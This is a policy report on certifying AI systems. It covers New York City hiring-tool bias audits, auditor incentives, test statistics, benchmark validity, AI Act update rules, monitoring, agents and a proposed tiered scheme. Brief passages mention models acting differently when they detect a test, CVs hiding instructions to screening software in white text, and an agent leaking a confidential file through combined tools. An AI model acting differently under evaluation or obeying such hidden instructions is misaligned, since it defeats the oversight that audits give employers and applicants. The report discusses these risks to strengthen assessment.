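Since July 2023, New York City has required yearly bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Under Local Law 144, the employer must have an independent auditor check the tool and must publish a summary. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that an independent auditor may not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or have a financial interest in an organisation that did. The companies whose tools are audited still pay the auditors' fees.

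The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign (the "four-fifths rule"), but the New York law sets no pass mark.

Few audits are easy to find. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports 14 audits for the 267 of those employers that had open jobs in the city. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

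Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination. They found 116 audits by 11 auditors, and the quality was poor:

- Most audits (83%) lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, 28% of the impact ratios could really have been below 0.8. If they all belonged to the group in question, the figure would be 70%.
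- Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator.
- The law compares each group with the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. In 54% of the audits at least one did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.
- One auditor awarded passes even when the demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

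The evidence on leniency is mixed. Auditors did not hide every bad result, since 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. One possible reason is that, without a pass mark, a bad result does the client less harm, so the auditor has less reason to make it look better. The published audits may also look better than the full set, since an employer can stop using a tool after a poor result and publish nothing.

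The rules leave auditors a lot of room to disagree. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't settle how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. One auditor could check only the impact ratios, while *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* also examines how the company controls and assesses the risk of bias. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to run these audits at Eticas, an audit firm. Their *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports problems with data, metrics and the impact ratio itself.

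Public enforcement did not make up for weak audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the state comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, published in December 2025. The city agency that enforces the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

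According to DLA Piper, the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to have the tools demonstrated.

The New York evidence applies to other AI certification more directly than the factory or website evidence, because it also concerns AI products. It is still only indirect evidence of how far auditors agree, since most of them audited different tools. A better test would have several auditors assess the same system independently and check whether they reached the same conclusion. Testing laboratories already do this with physical samples, a practice called proficiency testing.

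### How many assessors, and at what price?

Under the AI Act, demand for notified bodies will come mainly from providers of biometric systems and of products such as medical devices, since most other providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database called NANDO, where providers can check whether a body is designated to assess their kind of system.

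When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost the provider of an average high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500. At an assumed rate of €1,000 a day, that would pay for about three to seven days' work. An assessor could read a technical file in that time, but probably couldn't also build and run an independent set of tests. The prices in Gujarat are a warning that an audit priced below the cost of gathering the evidence it is supposed to contain probably omits that evidence.

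The UK has a sizeable market in AI assurance, the government's term for checking and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that more than 524 companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. According to the department, customers can't easily judge a provider's quality, too few people have the right mix of skills, and assessors often can't get the information they need about the systems they assess.

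Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, in June 2026 to work on these problems. The roadmap had planned for such a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. These could help buyers recognise a competent assessor, but they would not change who pays for the assessment.

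Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators of the leading AI developers depend on those companies for access to future models, so even an evaluator that takes no fee may feel pressure to soften a finding. At the start of 2026, they estimated that the specialised workforce was probably only a few hundred full-time staff. Apollo Research, one of the best-known evaluators, had about 15 to 20 people.

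### Which remedies would work?

Paying assessors from a pool and assigning them at random has the best evidence behind it, though the two measures were tested only as part of the Gujarat package. A levy on AI providers could fund such a pool. Random assignment also requires several competent assessors to choose from, which is realistic for hiring software but harder for the most advanced models. The AI Act's rules for the few assessments the AI Office is responsible for only partly follow this approach, because the provider still pays the assessor directly.

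Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay for assessments, since insurers lose money if an assessment misses a risk. That gives insurers a good reason to want accurate results, but only about losses they might have to cover. Job applicants who never learn that a ranking was biased won't make a claim, so an insurer could be happy with an auditor who misses the bias. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model yet because there is so little evidence.

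Rotating auditors looks weak on its own. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could serve a plant, and auditors still reported false readings, presumably because the next firm also wanted the plant's business. A new auditor also has to learn an unfamiliar system.

Back-checks are more promising and need not cover every audit. If each result has a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor who falsifies one result will probably go undetected, but one who falsifies ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them checked. To allow back-checks of AI audits, the client would have to keep the exact version the auditor examined, and the regulator would have to decide in advance how large a difference between two sets of results counts as an error.

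Publishing the reports lets outsiders criticize them. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of New York's audits only because the law required companies to post the audits. They recommend a central public archive, a standard format that software can read, and a version number for each tool. These cheap improvements would not stop an auditor from choosing easy test data, but they would make that choice easier for others to notice.

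Regulators could do the assessments themselves, and they don't depend on fees from satisfied clients. But they can lack the skill, as the New York agency did, and Brundage and colleagues note that governments struggle to match private salaries. A regulator without enough experts may also hand the work back to the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

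The Boeing case is also the best argument for keeping paid assessors despite their faults, because without them companies would often certify themselves. A regulator with a small expert staff would probably do more good by rechecking a sample of private assessments than by trying to do every assessment itself.

Accreditation bodies could also measure leniency directly by secretly submitting deliberately faulty systems to a certifier and counting how many pass. This would give buyers an estimate of the share of unsound systems that get certified, which is the most important figure in the arithmetic. A certifier that passed 40% of the faulty systems would have to explain why, even if its written procedures were good.

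## Can a certificate stay true of a changing system?

Even an honest and thorough assessor can issue a certificate that is wrong three months later, because the system or its use has changed. The recruitment company may retrain its software, the developer of the underlying model may release a new version, or an employer may start using the rankings to decide promotions.

Sceptics argue that AI products are poorly suited to certification because assessors can't reliably measure qualities such as fairness and robustness, and because these qualities change too quickly for a measurement to be useful. Defenders reply that a certificate can be both true and useful if it covers only one measured property of one version in one use, it expires on a stated date, and someone monitors the system until then.

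### What a clean test supports

When a system passes every test, a rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate at three divided by the number of tests. A system that fails each case with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent cases. This chance is 5% when *p* is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*, and smaller at any higher failure rate.

If the recruitment company claims that its software attributes the wrong work history to fewer than 1 in 10,000 applicants, the assessor needs about 30,000 cases without such an error. At five minutes per case, checking them by hand would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. A single failure would raise the number of cases needed to about 47,000. For a claim of fewer than 1 in a million, the assessor needs about 3 million cases without an error, so this kind of testing can't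 establish that a very rare failure is rare enough.

Measuring fairness requires a different calculation but a similar amount of data. If the software shortlists about 20% of applicants, an assessor needs roughly 12,300 men and 12,300 women to estimate the gap between their shortlisting rates to within one percentage point. That is feasible for a product that handles a million applications a year, so the sceptics are wrong to say nobody can measure such things. But the result applies only under certain conditions.

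### What breaks the inference

The test cases have to resemble real use. Suppose the assessor finds no errors in the 30,000 applications, all originally written in English. If one in ten of the applications that customers receive is a machine translation, and the software gets 1% of those wrong, its real error rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit.

The cases also have to be independent. An assessor short of data might take 1,000 real CVs and make 30 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the versions of each CV tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 1,000 trials than 30,000, and the assessor can claim only that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

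A system can also pass by luck if the company has it tested enough times. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of making no errors on 30,000 cases. If the company can keep resubmitting it for fresh tests and report only the best result, the system has a better than even chance of an error-free test within 14 attempts. A certifier should therefore record every attempt, including those at other certifiers.

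The calculation doesn't apply to attacks. An application that hides instructions to the software in white text on a white page is not a random draw from past applications, and other applicants will copy the trick if it works. A test with no errors on ordinary applications is no evidence of how the system handles such attacks.

An update also invalidates the inference, but retesting can take much less work than the original test. The assessor can run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 applications and ask people to review only the cases where the results differ. If there are 200 of these, the review takes about 17 hours. The company must not see the test applications, though, or it could tune the new version to them.

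No such shortcut is available when the software is put to a new use, such as a move from warehouse jobs to care jobs, because the applicants are different and "good" means something else.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

Assessors of language models often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark result is easy to repeat, but a certificate usually has to cover something broader than the score, such as reasoning or harmlessness.

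*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences, focusing on construct validity, the problem NIST raises about "hireability" scores. It warns that when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to the quality it is supposed to measure, a high score can be irrelevant or even misleading, and policy based on it lacks sound evidence. It calls for better reporting and provides a checklist for benchmark designers.

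*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two older ideas from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same quality agree with each other. If two fairness benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders, they would be measuring different things. Discriminant validity means that tests of different qualities can be told apart by their results. A fairness benchmark that ranked models in almost the same order as a general knowledge quiz might mostly be measuring knowledge.

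Adding questions to a test makes its score more precise but doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing. A score of 92% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so an assessor can't be sure that the model beats a pass mark of 90%. With 50,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about a quarter of a point. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a valid set of questions may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

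This is the sceptics' best evidence. It counts heavily against certificates for broad qualities such as "trustworthy" or "safe", but much less against a claim about how often software attributes the wrong work history to an applicant, because the test for that claim samples the work the software actually does.

### Which changes require a new assessment

The AI Act handles updates through the concept of a substantial modification. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines this as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128*, part of the preamble, lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

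According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if the provider sells no more copies and only the current deployer keeps using it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls the result a "new" system whose provider has to wait for a new certificate. The provider does have to wait where a notified body is involved, but the recruitment company uses internal control, so it only has to repeat its own assessment.

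It is often hard to tell whether a change is substantial. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. (The think tank that published the paper, CERRE, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) If the retailer feeds in attendance records to rank its own staff for promotion and adds a tool that analyses video interviews, the modification is probably substantial. Schnurr finds these changes less clear:

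- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the last 12 months of applications, which slightly changes the results for some groups.
- It lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, without touching the code or the data.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly.

For a system with a certificate under Annex VII, the notified body decides whether a change requires a new assessment. The provider must tell it about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex VII*. If the notified body approves the change instead of requiring a new assessment, it adds a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides whether its own change is large enough to require reassessment, and it has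 an obvious incentive to decide that it isn't.

A very strict rule would also do harm. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists new alert thresholds and fixes for newly observed failures among the changes that can matter for conformity assessment, so a company that discovers a bias might delay the fix to avoid the paperwork. Schnurr therefore wants to exempt routine updates, and points out that the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect, which makes reassessment less burdensome than it sounds.

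But small changes can add up. If each monthly update widens the gap between men and women by 0.2 percentage points, no single update looks important, but after a year the gap has grown by 2.4 points. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. A company can protect itself more simply by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with last month's.

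### Approving changes in advance

A provider can avoid reassessment by planning its changes. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. A company that retrains its software in-house and then releases it can rely on Article 3, whose definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

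Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A plan that says only "We will retrain the model on recent applications" could cover almost any change. A useful plan would also limit which data the provider may add, specify the tests each version must pass, and require the old version to stay in use if the new one fails.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed version of this idea. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that a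 manufacturer record but not implement a change that fails its acceptance criteria.

The FDA's approach is better than internal control because an outsider reads the plan before anyone relies on it. In the EU, notified bodies can do the same for diagnostic software, but nobody outside the recruitment company has to approve its plan.

Neither the AI Act nor the NIST framework explicitly calls for an estimate of how often future versions of a system will fail. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the accuracy that users can expect, but doesn't prescribe how to measure it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a paper on fine-tuned models (existing models that a company trains further on its own data), argues that if the provider retrains the system, this figure should describe the training recipe, because one version's accuracy doesn't describe the next version's.

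Each trained version therefore counts as one trial. Suppose the company runs its recipe 20 times and all 20 versions pass its fairness test. By the same 3/*n* rule, up to about 15% of future versions could still fail, however many applications the company used to test each one. To claim that fewer than 1% will fail, it would need about 300 training runs, all producing versions that pass. Few companies will pay for that, and next year's training data will differ anyway. A plan therefore can't replace testing each version before release, but the company can use it to set the tests and limits in advance, before it knows which choices would suit it.

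### Watching the system after sale

Some failures appear without any update to the system. If many applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot, software that learned from older CVs may rank them badly. The shift in how applicants write isn't a substantial modification because the system itself hasn't changed.

The Act relies on monitoring to catch such failures. *Article 72*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks, and the provider must include its monitoring plan in the technical documentation. But the article doesn't specify a sample size, a frequency, or a threshold at which the provider must act.

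The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The original Act would have made the template binding, but the European Union made it voluntary in 2026 so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organisations. This will also make providers' plans harder to compare. Monitoring will probably be weakest for police systems, because the monitoring duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement.

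If a notified body finds that a system it certified no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 44*. But retesting the system during periodic audits is optional, so the notified body could pass the company at several audits without testing the current version.

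*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) criticises the Act for not specifying how confident anyone should be in a claim of conformity, how long the claim holds, or what share of certified systems may turn out to be unacceptable. The criticism about duration is slightly too strong, since certificates from notified bodies last at most four or five years. But those limits don't depend on how fast a product changes, and the criticism applies fully to the declarations that most Annex III providers will sign, which have no expiry date.

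### When somebody else changes the system

The recruitment company doesn't control the model its software runs on. If the developer replaces that model, the company's test results describe a product it no longer sells, and the company may not know. The Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who makes the change, so the company could be selling a substantially modified system by accident.

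The company's main protection is the written agreement that the Act requires it to have with the developer. Article 25(4) doesn't specifically mention notice of updates, so the company should ask for it, along with the right to stay on a fixed version while it tests the new one. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get either, and even a large one will have to switch versions when the developer retires the old one.

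The contract should also cover anything that can alter the output, not only changes to the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that uncertainty about where a model ends and a system begins makes it unclear what counts as a modification and who is the provider. For example, a developer might rewrite the hidden instructions that a trained model receives with every request, then honestly report that the model hasn't changed even though the rankings have shifted.

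The company can also check for unannounced changes itself by running a fixed set of old applications through the software every day. If an update changes the result for 1% of applications, a set of 300 has about a 95% chance of revealing it. This works best when the software normally gives the same answer to the same input. Otherwise, the company has to compare average results, which takes more applications.

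A vendor can also miss changes its customer makes. When the retailer in Schnurr's example turns the vendor's product into a tool for promotions, the retailer becomes the provider and needs a new assessment. Under the amended Article 25(2), the vendor must generally supply documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor may not know its help is needed. Job applicants may also see the vendor's CE marking on a system the vendor never assessed.

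Hospitals face a harder version of this problem when they connect several products. Schnurr describes one system that estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another that monitors the patient afterwards, using the estimate to set its alarm thresholds. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose their risk scores fall as a result. The second system then relaxes its thresholds for them and may miss a patient who is getting worse, although nobody has modified it and both products' certificates are still valid.

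Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and the preamble (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 155*) extends this to other devices and software. But the maker of the first system may not know what the hospital has connected to it. The hospital is better placed to test the combination, ideally by running past patients' records through the whole chain before it accepts an update.

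### Agents that acquire new tools

Agents are probably the hardest AI systems to certify. A company might license a general-purpose assistant for all its staff without intending to use it for anything high-risk. Then the developer adds the ability to plan, search files and use other programs. If someone asks the assistant to "sort out the applications for the warehouse job", it might now read the CVs, rank the candidates and email the unsuccessful ones.

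Under Article 25(1)(c), whoever changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Schnurr points out that this rule doesn't suit an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because nobody decided to change the purpose. There is also no initial conformity assessment to compare the new behaviour with, since the agent never needed one.

Interactions between tools make an agent harder to test thoroughly. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, ignoring the order in which it uses them. Testing every tool separately wouldn't show that the agent can find a confidential file with one tool and publish it with another.

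A certificate could stay true for longer if it covered a limit on what the agent can do. Suppose separate software blocks every outgoing rejection until a person approves it. An assessor can inspect that software and try to get around it. The result doesn't depend on how the agent's model reasons, so it can still hold after a model update. It may not hold if the agent gains a new tool, such as a second email account that the block doesn't cover. A certificate for an agent should therefore list the agent's tools and permissions and lapse when somebody adds one.

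### Versions, expiry dates and monitoring

Certifiers have several ways to keep a certificate in step with the system:

| Option | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned certificate | Covers only the version that the assessor tested | A new check for each release | Misses changes in the users or their data |
| Automatic lapse | Ends on a fixed date or after a listed event | Retesting, even when nothing has changed | The system can change the day after the test |
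| Approved change plan | Covers future versions that pass agreed tests | Designing the tests and running them on every version | A vague plan approves almost anything |
| Continuous monitoring | Stays valid while results in real use stay within set limits | Access to data, and people to review cases | Finds failures only after they happen |

*Conformance as a Distribution* proposes a strict form of versioning in which any change to a system's configuration digest, a fingerprint of its set-up, counts as a substantial modification. Companies could no longer argue about which changes count, and buyers could check whether they have the certified version. But correcting a spelling mistake in the set-up could have the same legal effect as replacing the model. The rule would work better if a changed fingerprint triggered a quick automatic comparison with the old version, and a full assessment only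 if the results differed by more than a set amount. A fingerprint also can't reveal an unannounced update to a model that the company accesses only through a supplier's online interface, unless the supplier provides a fingerprint too.

An expiry date should depend on how quickly the product changes. Suppose each monthly update has a 5% chance of introducing an unfair gap, as in the earlier example, and the company catches none of them. The chance that the original finding still holds is 86% after three months, 74% after six, and about 9% after a four-year term. A buyer who wants at least an 80% chance would need a new test every four months. Software updated once a year could reasonably have a much longer term, but it would still need an expiry date because its users change.

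Monitoring can cover the time between tests, and the higher assurance levels for frontier developers are based on it. It works well only if somebody can recognise a failure. If the recruitment company's reviewers check a random 1% of a million applications a year, they see about 27 a day. If the rate of serious errors rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the reviewers would take about five weeks on average to see the first one, and by then the software would have made about 100. Reviewing more applications would shorten the delay but raise the cost in proportion.

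That delay may be tolerable in recruitment if the company can find the people affected and reconsider their applications, but not for a system whose first serious failure could kill someone. For that kind of system, a versioned certificate that blocks untested updates is worth having even though it slows releases, and monitoring is better used to check that the original tests were right.

All these arrangements depend on buyers knowing when a certificate has ended. A badge on a website looks the same after the certificate lapses, so it should link to a page where the certifier lists the version covered and the certificate's current status.

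## What a tiered scheme must add, with a worked example

The company with the recruitment software could easily keep three files: one for its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, one to show American customers that it follows NIST's framework, and one for the AI Act. Much of the content would be the same. A new certification scheme will cost far less if it can reuse that content, so its designers need to know how much of the evidence for one framework can be used for another.

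### Can evidence for one framework serve another?

A crosswalk is a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act, and argues that the usual crosswalks are incomplete and sometimes misleading. The matches are many-to-many. A company's general data policy may help it meet Article 10 of the Act, for example, but the Act also requires evidence about each high-risk system.

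The three frameworks can also lead to different verdicts on the same system. A bank's credit-scoring system is legally high-risk even if the bank measures the remaining risk and finds it small. Dhiman recommends recording every verdict separately and never averaging them. That seems right, because a bank can't offset a legal duty with its own favourable risk estimate.

Dhiman still thinks a company can keep one library of evidence, with each item linked to every requirement it supports. The saving is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Dhiman lists a trial on real systems as future work.

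Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, explain why many matches are only partial. Two texts may define the same word differently, or one may require ("shall") what the other only recommends ("should"). If the law requires what a standard only recommends, a company that ignored the recommendation would conform to the standard but break the law. Some crosswalks are less detailed. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), for instance, matches the purpose of each control and isn't meant to show compliance article by article.

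Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work at the audit firm Eticas, are more explicit about how much a match matters. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* links their catalogue of 70 risks to 18 outside frameworks in three groups. A match with the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 helps justify an audit on regulatory grounds. A match with NIST's framework shows agreement with established practice, and a match with an academic catalogue mainly helps researchers compare terms. They also label each match as exact, close, broad, narrow or merely related.

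The risk that matters most for the recruitment software, worse outcomes for protected groups, has ten matches in eight frameworks. Nine are close and one is broad. Galdon Clavell and her co-authors avoid claiming an exact match because a harm, such as a biased ranking, is a different kind of thing from an activity, such as the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001.

The labels depend on judgment, though. One of the nine close matches is with the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which the same paper elsewhere calls a distinct and narrower provision. Another auditor might have marked it as only related. The top group also includes both the AI Act and AIUC's private standard for agents, although only the Act is binding.

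When no match is good enough, Galdon Clavell and colleagues prefer to name the gap. They found that their catalogue covers seven of the 12 risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile directly and four partly. They list the remaining risk, intellectual property, as a gap and tell users to look elsewhere for it.

### One requirement in three frameworks

Suppose the recruitment company trained its software on 40,000 past applications for warehouse jobs, and women sent 4,800 of them, or 12%. Women now send 35% of the applications that its customers receive. (These figures and all the later ones about the software are invented.)

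The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires datasets that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". They must suit the people and setting the provider intends the system for. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, address them, and identify gaps in the data. But the article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", and the appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance* points out that it doesn't comprehensively define data governance.

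| Framework | Where | What the company does | Could it pass with 12% women? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Article 10 | Uses sufficiently representative data, looks for bias and acts on it | Doubtful, but the provider is the first to judge |
| NIST framework | Map 2.3, Measure 2.11 | Documents how it selected the data, evaluates fairness and records the results | Yes, if it records the shortfall |
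| ISO/IEC 42001 | Annex A, controls on data | Sets its own requirements for data quality and meets them | Yes, if it required only 10% |

Most of the evidence for all three could come from one record of the dataset that lists its sources, the number of applicants by sex and trade, and the results of the bias checks. Even if an ISO auditor accepted that record and the company could truthfully claim to follow NIST, an authority could still find a breach of Article 10.

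An employer also couldn't learn from the record whether the software treats women fairly. Software trained on a dataset with equal numbers of men and women would still learn to prefer men if the managers who made the past hiring decisions did.

### Six gaps

A company that follows all three frameworks still leaves its customers with several unanswered questions. The table lists each question, the provision that leaves it open, and the part of a scheme that would answer it.

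| Gap | Provision that leaves it open | What a scheme would add |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of systems below the high-risk class have no official way to prove quality | AI Act, Article 95 | Risk tiers that include ordinary software |
| Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves | AI Act, Article 43(2) and Annex VI | A minimum assurance level for each risk tier, with an outside assessor |
| There are no numerical pass marks | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15; NIST's Measure function; ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | Published limits for each use |
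| An organisation's certificate doesn't describe any particular system | ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 4 to 10 | A certificate for a named version, with the organisation's certificate as supporting evidence |
| Deployers reuse models and systems in ways that nobody assessed | AI Act, Article 25 | A list of permitted uses and settings, and a new test for anything else |
| The EU and the US don't recognise each other's assessments | AI Act, Article 39; NIST offers no certificate to recognise | A common format for evidence |

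Pass marks have to differ between uses. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that misunderstands some accents. The acceptable error rate may differ between ambulance dispatch and primary school assessments, but the standards they examined apply to any AI system.

A tiered scheme can only partly fill the gap in Article 25. A customer that changes only a setting may still count as a deployer, even if the change makes the results much less fair.

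Article 39 lets assessors from outside the EU act as notified bodies only if the EU has an agreement with their country, and it has no such agreement with the US that covers AI. A private scheme can't create one, but it can publish raw counts, such as how many men and women the software shortlisted, so that an assessor in the EU or the US can apply the local limit without repeating the test. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that detailed mappings between standards could eventually support agreements on equivalence.

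### An illustrative scheme

The following illustrative design has three risk tiers and three assurance levels. Its limits would need trials before anyone relied on them.

| Risk tier | Example | Documents reviewed | System tested | System investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: errors are easy to notice and undo | Spam filter | Minimum | Optional | Optional |
| Medium: errors could do serious harm, but people normally catch them first | Software that writes up hospital meetings | Not enough | Minimum | Optional |
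| High: errors can cost people their health, livelihood or rights | CV-screening software | Not enough | Not enough | Minimum |

At the first level, an outside assessor reads the provider's documents and test results. At the second, the assessor also runs independent tests on the version that customers use. In an investigation, the assessor also gets access to the training data, logs and staff, and finds out how customers actually use the product. The levels have descriptive names, like those of the Common Criteria.

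The minimums are based on Brundage and colleagues' point that a lower level of frontier audit may be appropriate where an auditor's mistake would do less harm, because a deeper check would cost more than the extra assurance is worth. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies that build their own AI agents, is a partial precedent. Its controls include documentation and logs at the lowest tier, a kill switch and closer monitoring at the middle tier, and third-party validation and sometimes board approval at the highest. In ARC, third-party validation is one control among several, whereas the design here has a separate scale for the depth of the check.

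Somebody has to assign the risk tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to advanced models, compares developers, regulators and an independent evaluation body for the role. Developers are fast, but nobody verifies their choice. Regulators have authority, but they are slow and their categories are coarse. The proposal favours the independent body, and so does the illustrative scheme, in which a committee publishes a list of uses with their tiers. A provider can apply for a lower tier but can't assign itself one.

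The other rules are:

- Criteria: the committee publishes numerical limits for each use and reviews them every year.
- Assessor: providers pay into a pool, which assigns an accredited assessor at random.
- Evidence: for tests and investigations, the assessor uses data that the provider has not seen, and keeps the raw results and a copy of the version.
- Aggregation: a product must meet every limit. If the provider withholds evidence, it gets no certificate.
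- Performance grades: each measured result gets its own grade of fail, pass or high. There is no overall grade.
- Validity: a certificate covers one version for up to 12 months. After an update, the assessor compares the old and new versions on the same cases. If more than 1% of decisions change, the new version needs a full test.
- Public report: one page gives the product's class under the AI Act, its risk tier, the assurance level, each result with its margin of error, the permitted settings, anything the assessor didn't test, and the number of attempts.
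- Withdrawal: the certifier suspends a certificate if results in real use fall below a limit, and withdraws it if the provider hasn't fixed the fault within 30 days. A public register shows the current status.
- Appeals: the provider can appeal to people who took no part in the decision, but the certificate stays suspended in the meantime. Employers and job applicants can also complain.

The aggregation rule resembles the weakest-link rule of Kim and colleagues, except that missing evidence no longer produces a rating of its own. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also grade by the worst result, and they illustrate the reason with published test results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. When the model's input contained someone's email address, the model never revealed it under a plain test, but did so in 51% of trials after seeing one example of such a leak and in 84% after seeing three.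 The average, 45%, hides both the good result and the very bad one. Their method gives the model an E, the lowest of five grades, and adds the label "systemic" because more than one test went badly. The illustrative scheme should copy that label so that readers can tell a single fault from a general failure.

Their example also shows that assessors can set numerical limits for AI. The threshold for the worst severity rating is 60% when a model reveals personal data that a user has just entered. It falls to 30% for personal data memorised in training, because the user does not know about the exposure. They call these limits a first pass. They keep most of their other limits private, which makes sense for a company that sells audits, but a public scheme would have to publish them all.

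### Choosing a limit for fairness

The familiar limit in US employment practice is the four-fifths guideline, an impact ratio of 0.80. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 and are now abandoning.

In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines. An article in the National Law Review reports that the final decision is projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the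 EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

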